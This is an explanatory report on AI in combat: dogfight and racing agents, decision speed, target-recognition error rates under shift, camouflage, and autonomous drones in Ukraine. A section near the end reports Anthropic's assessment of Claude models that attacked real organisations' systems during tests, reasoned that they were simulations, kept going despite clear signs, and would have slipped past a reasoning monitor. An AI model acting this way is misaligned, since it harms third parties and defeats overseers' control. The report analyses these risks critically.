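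Officials called the results impressive but declined to give details, Breaking Defense reported, so nobody outside the programme knows who won. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that the team could test such software safely. The flights are good evidence that an AI can fly close to another aircraft without endangering it, but they don't show that it fights better than a pilot.

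The German company Helsing has developed an agent called Centaur for combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fire missiles at opponents too far away to see. Centaur learned by playing against itself in simulation. The Swedish manufacturer Saab installed it in a Gripen E fighter and made three flights over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the software takes in the mission plan, the rules of engagement and sensor data, and that it can manoeuvre the aircraft, engage targets and coordinate with other aircraft.

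Centaur had less authority than that in the tests. It flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles at a crewed Gripen D, and Helsing (2025) says a safety pilot could take back control at any time. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that the testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles. An airborne radar aircraft supplied extra target data, but in some scenarios the testers cut off the command-and-control data to see how well the agent performed without it.

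Helsing says Centaur has human-level ability to control aircraft in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, who flew with it, said it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. Both companies have a stake in how Centaur is judged, and the accounts give no win-loss score. Helsing also estimates that the agent gained about 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours, but that figure doesn't show how well it fights.

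In 2026 the X-62A's AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes them as successful. This is an advance on the 2020 simulator, which gave the agent its opponent's exact position. But the test team had supplied the target, so the software didn't have to work out whether it was hostile.

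The US Air Force is also buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. They have no safety pilot on board. In February 2026 General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours using another company's autonomy software, in what Army Recognition (2026) calls supervised autonomy. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A switched from one company's software to another's during a flight.

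In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. According to Anduril's account, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the software took in data on the target's position and movement, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired. The target existed only as data, so the test did not show whether the YFQ-44A could hit a real aircraft. Turkish and Australian drones had already fired missiles at physical target drones in December 2025, and the Australian shot hit.

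The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". It also quotes a general saying they can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The statements are compatible if the pilot orders an attack on a particular aircraft and the drone handles the rest, as happened in July. They would conflict if the pilot defined only an area and a type of target.

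### Racing against champions

Drone racing has produced better public data, because organisers record times and crashes. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology entered a race in Abu Dhabi with a system called MonoRace. The drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long. The organisers built the drones and banned outside help with navigation, so each AI drone had to navigate with one camera and a motion sensor.

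*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drone works. One neural network finds the gates in the camera's images, and the drone compares them with a map of the course to estimate where it is. A second, very small network turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained the second network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They varied the simulated drone's physical properties, often by 40 or 50 percent, so that the network would cope with a real drone that didn't quite match the simulated one.

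MonoRace reached 100 kilometres an hour, a speed at which it travelled about 30 centimetres between camera images. It beat three human world champions in successive knockout heats, finishing the first two in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The organisers recorded no finishing time for its opponents in any of the three heats, or for MonoRace in the final. In other heats, humans finished in times such as 19.14 and 20.74 seconds. So the AI was clearly faster, but it won the tournament partly because its opponents failed to complete the course, perhaps from pushing to keep up.

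Speed also made the drone less reliable. The network that won the solo time trial completed five of its seven flights (71%), while a much slower network completed 38 of 43 (88%). Both of the faster network's crashes happened when violent manoeuvres overloaded the motion sensor, a problem the team then found a way around. In a separate race between four AI drones, MonoRace flew into another drone because it had no way to detect and avoid them.

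A human won the next championship, in January 2026, when Minchan Kim of South Korea beat a drone from another AI team, TII Racing, by five heats to four. According to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), Kim often let the AI take an early lead, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover. A TII researcher, Aaesha Al Shehhi, said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones could also make the AI lose control. The result shows a person finding an opponent's weakness during a contest and changing tactics to exploit it. It doesn't mean that the machines had got worse, because the two championships involved different AI teams.

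### Why the skill does not carry over by itself

In all these contests, the designers knew what winning meant. A racing drone has to get through the gates quickly, and the AlphaDogfight agent had to damage its opponent and stay above 1,000 feet. A designer could write a score for the rocket truck too, but would have to decide how many escaped launchers are as bad as killing one farmer.

The agents also never had to identify their opponent, because the AlphaDogfight simulator contained only one other aircraft and it was always hostile. None of the rewards that Pope and colleagues list penalises shooting at a friendly aircraft or an airliner, because the simulator included neither. An agent trained this way may be superb at getting into position to fire, but it has had no practice in holding fire. In terms of the four functions in the 2000 model of automation, the contests mainly tested how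 quickly and accurately the machine acted. Mistakes that kill the wrong people often begin at an earlier stage, when a person or machine identifies the target.

Finally, engineers understand how an F-16 or a small drone moves, so the simulators were good, but they still left things out. MonoRace's simulator predicted real lap times well but crashes less well, because it didn't accurately model the drone's errors in working out its position from camera images. *On Your Own* (2025), another racing project, found a similar gap. Its drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with instruments that let engineers check and fine-tune the system, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without them. A battlefield has no such instruments, and the enemy will try to make conditions as unlike the simulator as possible.

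Engineers are closing some of these gaps. MonoRace worked without the external tracking that earlier racing systems relied on, and the X-62A now uses a real sensor. A simulator can vary a drone's air resistance by 40 percent, but it's much less clear how to simulate whether a driver is a farmer or a soldier, because there is no comparable setting for a person's intentions. According to DARPA, James Valpiani, then one of its programme managers, said in 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war. His programme is meant to answer them for combat beyond visual range.

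### Few decisions are that fast

Critics of the argument from speed can accept the points above about missiles and dogfights but still object that such cases are unusual. Many tactical decisions take minutes or hours, and some of the faster ones allow an alternative to an instant attack. If the truck reaches the village, the staff can keep a camera on it and strike when it leaves. A drone that loses its link before anyone has picked a target can circle until the link returns, or fly home. These alternatives have drawbacks, but they are often less serious than the harm from a wrong attack.

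Sometimes the machine can act at once without attacking anyone. Lockheed Martin has tested software on the X-62A that steers the aircraft away from incoming missiles, and Army Recognition describes such systems as a last resort for an aircraft that has strayed into danger. A pilot may have only seconds to react, so the case for delegating the decision is strong. A false alarm usually wastes some fuel and loses a good position. If the invented example counts that loss as 1 instead of 100, the machine's extra errors add a loss of only 0.04.

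Supporters of delegation can reply that a person who has time to make one decision may not have time to make many at once. Suppose 30 attack drones will reach a base in two minutes, and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one. The officer can check only six before they arrive. The base could assign more officers, but the attacker could probably match them with more drones at lower cost.

This reply works for air defence, but not far beyond it. An officer can authorise a gun to shoot at every small drone approaching the base for the next two minutes, and if there are no friendly drones in the air, very little can go wrong. Giving the same permission for every truck on a road would be reckless. Even in air defence, people don't always have to be left out of the decision. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry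 requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, and that interceptor drones with AI assistance have success rates of up to 95%.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is a "nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. If Hoskins is right, a rule like Ukraine's protects people less than it appears to. But that pressure is also a reason to give operators more time where possible, and most tactical decisions allow it.

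### When both sides automate

A deeper objection is that automation creates the speed it is supposed to cope with. If one side's weapons react in two seconds, the other side can't take 20, so it automates too. Wandt told reporters at the Gripen briefing that AI enables "even more fast-moving decision making and fast-moving warfare". This gives Saab's customers an advantage only until their opponents buy something similar. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely.

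The expected-loss rule shows how this can happen even if everyone is sensible. Imagine two patrols facing each other across a border. As before, the machine's extra errors add an expected loss of 4, and losing a patrol counts as a loss of 200. These numbers are invented too. While both sides wait for human approval, each has only a 1% chance of losing its patrol by waiting. The expected loss from waiting is 2, which is less than 4, so both sides keep their people in charge. If one side automates, the other's chance of losing its patrol by waiting rises to 10%. Its expected loss from waiting is now 20, so it automates as well.

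Both are then worse off than before. When people were in charge, each side could expect to lose 3 per encounter, 1 from human errors and 2 from waiting. Now each can expect to lose 5 from its own machine's errors, not counting the damage from the other side's mistakes. But neither can go back alone without raising its own expected loss to 21. Both sides may switch even if neither has automated yet, because with these numbers each should switch as soon as it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other already has.

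Machines can also react to each other's mistakes. Suppose one patrol's system mistakes a truck's backfire for a shot and opens fire. The other side's system detects a real attack and fires back, as its owners intended. The first system now has a real attack to respond to, and a single error may have started a battle before either commander understands what happened. Automated trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Commanders cannot reverse a missile strike afterwards, as stock exchanges could with some of those trades.

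The usual reply is that refusing to automate won't stop an enemy from automating, and the side that holds back may lose. The border example partly supports this, since a patrol that waits while the other side automates has by far the highest expected loss. But in the same example both sides would gain from staying slow together, so the reply supports an agreement to stay slow more than it supports a race to automate.

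A more specific reply is that some kinds of automation don't add to the spiral. Two ships with automatic guns that can hit only incoming missiles pose no extra threat to each other, however fast the guns are. The danger comes from letting machines decide to attack crewed ships, vehicles or people. Armed forces could automate missile defence and evasion while leaving those attacks to humans. They could also limit how many times a system may fire before a person must renew its permission. A limit of two shots wouldn't prevent the mistake at the border, but it would probably end the exchange early.

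Checking that the other side has accepted such limits is difficult. Inspectors can count launchers, but they can't tell by looking at one whether it needs a person's approval to fire, and its owner may be able to change that with a software update.

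## Uncertainty and why good test scores can mislead

Anyone comparing the risk of delegating a decision with the risk of waiting needs to know how often the system is wrong. Developers measure this in tests, but a test covers only some vehicles, backgrounds and weather. Even an accurate test score can give a false impression of how many of the system's alarms will be right.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

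Noisy sensing means the sensor gives a poor picture of the object. Dust behind the suspected rocket truck, for example, might blur the outline of whatever is under its tarpaulin. More computing can help, because larger networks often handle degraded pictures better, and a second camera may help more. But if the tarpaulin hides the load completely, rockets and irrigation pipe look the same, and no amount of training will let the system tell them apart. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call this kind of error irreducible in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Language models have a similar problem when the reports they work from are incomplete or contradictory.

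Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. If a network learned from summer photographs of trucks in fields, it may fail to recognize a snow-covered truck in a town. Adding pictures from the new conditions reduces this uncertainty, but adding more summer photographs may not. Using a larger network does not reliably solve the problem either. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that look for landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. On unfamiliar terrain, the programs ranked differently, and larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones.

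Deliberate deception is a change an opponent makes to fool the sensor, such as hiding a launcher under a farmer's tarpaulin or parking a plywood launcher on the road. Training on known tricks helps until the opponent invents a new one.

Unclear goals create uncertainty about what the person giving an order wants. An order to destroy rocket launchers doesn't specify whether to attack a launcher its crew has abandoned or a truck carrying spare rockets. Even a perfect camera wouldn't resolve this. The law also leaves some questions open, such as who counts as a civilian. More data might help a model predict what a commander meant, but it can't settle questions the commander hasn't decided.

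### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 50 are targets. A recogniser finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Although both figures sound good, only about 19% of the alarms are right, because 2% of the other 9,950 objects is 199 false alarms, against about 47 real targets.

A stricter setting finds 80% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

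| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets found | about 47 | 40 |
| Targets missed | about 3 | 10 |
| False alarms | 199 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 19% | about 80% |

Which setting is better depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst can check each alarm in 20 seconds, checking all those from the looser setting takes 82 minutes, and very few targets are missed. If a weapon attacks whatever the software flags, it would hit about four wrong objects for every right one with the looser setting. With the stricter setting, one attack in five would still be a mistake, and ten targets would remain free to fire.

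Overall accuracy does not show this. The looser recogniser labels 98% of the objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5%. If half the objects in a laboratory test are targets, about 98% of the looser recogniser's alarms will be right, so the same software can look excellent there. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a label shift, meaning that each kind of object looks the same as before but the mix has changed.

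In harbours, where most boats are harmless, a detector that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested a way to spot uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary craft. The method wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless vessels overall and 12.3% of recreational boats. If 1,000 recreational boats approached a port for every attack boat (an invented ratio), the guards would get about 123 false alarms for each attack boat.

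### Target recognition in new conditions

The base-rate example relied on the recogniser's error rates staying the same in the field, but they often change. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images of the ground in any weather, day or night. On MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, networks score about 99%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on the same images with the vehicle blanked out. It still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so much of a network's high score can come from recognising the ground.

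Shaya then used a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network learned from images taken on sandstone and bare soil, and got 96.8% right on other images from those places. In factory, urban and woodland scenes it got 22.8%. Showing it only the vehicle raised this to 30.8%, so the background caused some of the errors, but most of the drop had some other cause. Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training, averaging 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest one and 26% at 45 degrees. A system that only had to tell a truck from a tank would probably do better than one choosing among 40 types.

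Accuracy is similarly uneven when AI systems classify camera images. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one classifier on military vehicles in three videos filmed in Ukraine. Its accuracy was 81% and 88% on two of the videos but 45% on the other. The test used only 289 images, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between videos, which an average would hide.

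Developers short of military images may rely on civilian ones. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European defence companies and research institutes, tried this with eight families of detection software. They used 3,316 frames of military footage that no developer could have used in training. The best program scored 29.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. For small objects seen from the air, no program scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure. Some of the low scores reflect how the programs were marked, since a program could lose points for drawing a box around a tank but leaving out the gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues also say that "reasonable performance" in military use remains an open question.

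Extra training can improve a model's test score without improving much else. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tuned the final layer of a general image model on 18 types of military vehicle. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. They then covered the pictures with simulated snow, in steps from no cover to complete cover. Averaged over all steps, the original model kept 54% of its clear-picture accuracy and the tuned model kept 36%. That works out at about 30% and 32% of pictures classified correctly, so the tuned model's lead fell from 32 points on clear pictures to about two. A much larger model with better initial training averaged about 63%, which suggests that computing helps with noisy sensing.

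### Holding fire when unsure

A system that makes more mistakes in snow would be less dangerous if it gave low confidence scores when it was likely to be wrong. This depends on calibration, the match between a system's confidence scores and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated network labels 100 vehicles "truck" with a confidence of 0.87, about 87 of them are trucks.

Designers can then add abstention, so that the system gives no answer when its score falls below a chosen threshold. It might hold fire, take another look or ask an officer. A higher threshold means fewer errors but more abstentions, and every abstention carries a risk, since the officer may be busy, the radio link may be down, or the truck may reach the village in the meantime.

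Abstention works only if the wrong answers get the lowest scores. Suppose a recogniser is right on 80% of images. With a perfect ranking, it could answer only those 80% and make no mistakes. If it had to answer 90%, it could be right on at most 89% of them. Real systems do worse because they give some wrong answers high scores. Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling the scores, the usual fix, does little to correct this. Turning every 0.95 into 0.80 may bring the scores closer to the system's true accuracy, but the images stay in nearly the same order, so a system that answers the same share of them will make nearly the same mistakes.

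A classifier's confidence scores become unreliable under distribution shift, when its inputs differ from its training data. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the labels it learned in training. If those are "truck", "tank" and "launcher", it has to label a combine harvester as one of the three, and it may do so with high confidence just because the other two labels fit even worse. Developers also check calibration on familiar images, so labels scored at 0.9 may be correct 90% of the time in testing but not on unfamiliar images.

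*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 networks that classify satellite and aerial images. On two of its datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points on clean images. Under simulated cloud, the gap grew to 25 points for networks first trained on ordinary photographs and 44 points for those first trained on satellite or aerial images. In the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the rule for withholding low-confidence answers let nearly all of them through. Two standard corrections didn't solve the problem. A third roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

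The military has known about this weakness for years. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program to Defense One, which headlined its article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well until conditions changed slightly, and its real accuracy was about 25%. Military Times quotes Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." We can infer little about current systems from that figure, but the cloud results show that the problem remains.

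Missing evidence may not lower a system's confidence either. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when it received a third of the usual video frames. Shaya found a related problem when the training images showed only some of the vehicles from the angle used in testing. At a 45-degree gap, the network correctly identified 9% of the images of vehicles without training images from that angle, and labeled 89.5% as a vehicle that had them. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, although the published figures count labels, not confidence scores.

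More careful abstention rules reduce errors but don't guarantee that they stay below a set limit. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested a monitor that screens a language model's answers in changed conditions and aims to keep errors below 10% of those it lets through. With two models, it let through 33% and 60% of the answers, and on average only 5% and 6% of those were wrong. But the error rate exceeded the limit in 4 of 27 tests with one model and 6 of 27 with the other. A simpler rule based on the model's uncertainty did about as well.

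It may be safer to decide when the system should abstain using facts that don't come from the network. A radar operator always knows the viewing angle, so Shaya suggests passing an image to an analyst whenever the angle is far from any in the reference library. Commanders could set similar rules for weather or terrain, for example by forbidding attacks in snow until someone has tested the weapon in snow. These rules won't catch every unfamiliar object, but they work even when the network's confidence is wrong.

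### Camouflage, decoys and disguise

Enemies can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on similar photographs, but 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral covers. The score measures both whether the detector names the vehicle correctly and how precisely it locates it. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

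The team then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. Even plain black bars across the vehicles raised it to 62.6. The generator drew multispectral covers badly, and scores on those improved only after the team tuned the generator with 14 real examples. Altered training pictures can therefore recover much of the loss, provided the defender knows what the disguise looks like.

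In Ukraine, the disguises keep changing. In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russian forces were painting zebra stripes on trucks to confuse drones. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that people would easily recognize the painted trucks, but a classifier would need thousands of new pictures, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media that the stripes wouldn't prevent strikes at all. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) points out that much of the effect depends on the drones' sensors, including whether they also use thermal cameras. None of these sources gave strike rates for painted and unpainted trucks, so it remains unclear whether the stripes work.

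Training a recogniser to accept more varied trucks makes it harder to fool with paint, but it may then mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military.

Decoys cause the opposite error, making a system find a target that isn't there. The Associated Press's *Operation False Target* (2024) describes a Russian factory that made hundreds of decoy drones to fly alongside armed ones. According to Ukrinform's summary of the investigation, radar couldn't distinguish the two, and decoys made up more than half of the drones then flying at Ukraine. People fall for decoys too. SOFX reported that in January 2026 a drone from Rubicon, a Russian military unit, hit a full-scale model of an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield. A fair test of recognition software would therefore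 also show the same decoys to human operators.

Distribution shift can also make the errors caused by deception harder to catch, even when it makes them less frequent. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) used driving scenes to test patches designed to make recognition software fail. Against one model, the patches worked 57.7% of the time on familiar footage and 35.4% on unfamiliar footage. On the familiar footage, the model nearly always failed by missing the object, whereas on the unfamiliar footage it mostly marked the wrong place or the wrong object. Another part of the system may register that a detection is missing, but a false detection gives no obvious sign of an error.

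The best defence may be evidence that the enemy can't easily fake. Reifschneider's harbour system compares what a boat looks like on camera with how it moves on radar. A disguised attack boat may pass for a pleasure craft, but to reach its target quickly it has to head there faster than pleasure craft normally do. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, launched from within four nautical miles, this check flagged 94–95% of the boats, compared with 12% for a speed check that ignored the target's position. No one has yet tried the method on a real attacker. Each simulation took the recorded track of a harmless vessel and replaced the end with an attack. An attacker who knows about the check can also slow down to avoid it, but would then take at least half an hour to arrive from six nautical miles away.

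### When an agent misreads its situation

An AI agent working through a long task can be wrong about its whole situation, which is a broader error than a recogniser mislabelling an object. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had given them access.

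In July the company described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The evidence was therefore good enough to show this, but the model misread it while trying to finish its task. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers gave it clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the signs were unmistakable.

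Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model's goals were unclear because its instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. When researchers made the instructions clearer by adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

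This evidence applies to language-model agents ordered to attack something, and hardly at all to a drone's image recogniser. The models controlled no weapons and ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released products. Such incidents appear to be rare, since a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. However, Anthropic had never deliberately tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

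In a comparable military failure, an agent that has practised in thousands of simulated battles might mistake a real one for another exercise. The agent's own account of the situation would be a poor safeguard. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The equivalent for a weapon is a physical lock that only a person can release, which works even if the agent misjudges the situation.

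## Weapons that have chosen targets in combat

Drones in Ukraine often finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Usually a person has already picked the target, and terminal guidance software only steers the drone to it. In a few reported cases, people gave the software a destination and left it to find a target. The evidence for those cases is much weaker, and most of it comes from a drone maker or one side in the war.

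### How a drone keeps hold of its target

The most common strike drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, explains why so many miss. The signal can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck going 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres. Hills and buildings can block the radio link. Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the link within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut the link by accident.

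Terminal guidance takes over before the drone reaches its target. Manufacturers told CSIS that a system called VGI-9 was one of the most widely used. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use its targeting function. On the way to the target, the pilot's screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link begins to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.

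The pilot finds the target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock, and the drone then dives by itself. It can continue without help if the link fails, but while the link holds, the pilot can still nudge it towards a weak spot, such as the thinner armour on a tank.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer that tracks a target the pilot has selected. It costs about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. From then on, one algorithm followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. The software only has to find the same truck in each new image, because the pilot has already identified whose truck it is and decided to attack it.

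If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it will arrive in 36 seconds. If a jammer cuts the link 300 metres from the target, the pilot can watch and correct the drone for about 25 seconds, and nobody can call it off for the last 11. A motorcycle that pulls up beside the truck in those 11 seconds will be in the blast. Terminal guidance shares this drawback with artillery shells, which can't be called off at any point in their flight, but the pilot does lose a last check that a working link would have allowed.

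CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes one such attack by Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade. A reconnaissance drone found a Russian vehicle, and a commander ordered a strike. The attack drone took off about 20 kilometres away and stayed locked on despite a poor link. Other drones then confirmed the hit. People made the decisions in the find and target steps and checked the result, while the software handled the end of the engage step.

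### The reported rise in hit rates

According to CSIS, this kind of guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Units that used to send eight or nine drones at a target can often send one or two. The two claims are roughly consistent, since hitting a target takes about seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

The improvement depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. The software might therefore double a skilled pilot's success rate, and could multiply a beginner's by five or more. It also shortens training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

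These figures come from interviews with people who make, buy or use the systems. The study doesn't give the number of flights behind the figures or compare manual and assisted drones against the same targets under the same jamming. If units saved their assisted drones for tanks and artillery, which are large and often slow or stationary, some of the improvement would come from the choice of target. The study also says the drones are likely to hit a tank, but not necessarily where the hit would destroy it.

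Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. CSIS, by contrast, says VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Both accounts may be right, because a truck on a smooth road is easier to follow than one that bounces and disappears behind bushes.

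Even an accurate hit rate would measure only how often a drone reaches the target its pilot marked. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones and mark the wrong vehicle ten times (an invented figure). At a 15% hit rate, the drones would hit one or two of the wrong vehicles, and at 75%, they would hit seven or eight. Better steering therefore leads to more deaths from pilots' mistakes, even though the share of hits that are mistakes stays at 10%.

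### From ten thousand drones a year to ten thousand in three months

Most newer figures cover how many of these drones Ukraine uses rather than how accurate they are. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, though this was an estimate because Ukraine hadn't announced a target.

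By September 2026, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 American-made Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres.

The published accounts don't make clear what "targeting" means here. Janes, which published Rozouvan's article, lists the Hornet's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes such drones as homing in on targets semi-autonomously. If a person marks each vehicle, the Hornet is a longer-range version of the FPV drone with a lock. If the software picks the vehicles, Ukraine has used autonomous weapons thousands of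 times, on a far larger scale than the other cases in this section. This difference between what a weapon can do and how its owner uses it also complicates the Pentagon's definition.

Ukraine's long-range drones have also moved towards more autonomy. In early 2025, operators still flew the Lyutyi, which strikes Russian oil refineries, mainly by hand during the last part of an attack. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's description of drones that find their way by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. According to this description, the software also analyses video to identify military equipment, so it does more than follow a marked object, although people still choose where to send the drone.

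Fibre-optic drones offer an alternative to software for countering jamming. Each drone trails a thin cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. But the Guard's choice weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to hand control to software, at least within the cable's range.

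### Ten drones in "Terminator mode"

Ukraine tested ten quadcopters at the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 without anyone marking targets for them, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a gaming entrepreneur who now has a drone company. He called this "Terminator mode", New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026.

People set the area, the number of drones and the launch time. Smith explains in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the drones flew towards the battlefield and then switched to onboard software, which searched for targets inside the area and attacked them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drones had no video link or other connection, so nobody could watch or intervene. Kokhanovskyy described the instructions as "Everything it sees will be killed."

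Human pilots later flew other drones over the area. From what they saw, the team concluded that the ten quadcopters had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so without video of the attacks it's hard to rule out that artillery or another drone was responsible. The count also doesn't account for all ten quadcopters. Several may have hit the same truck, and others may have crashed or found nothing.

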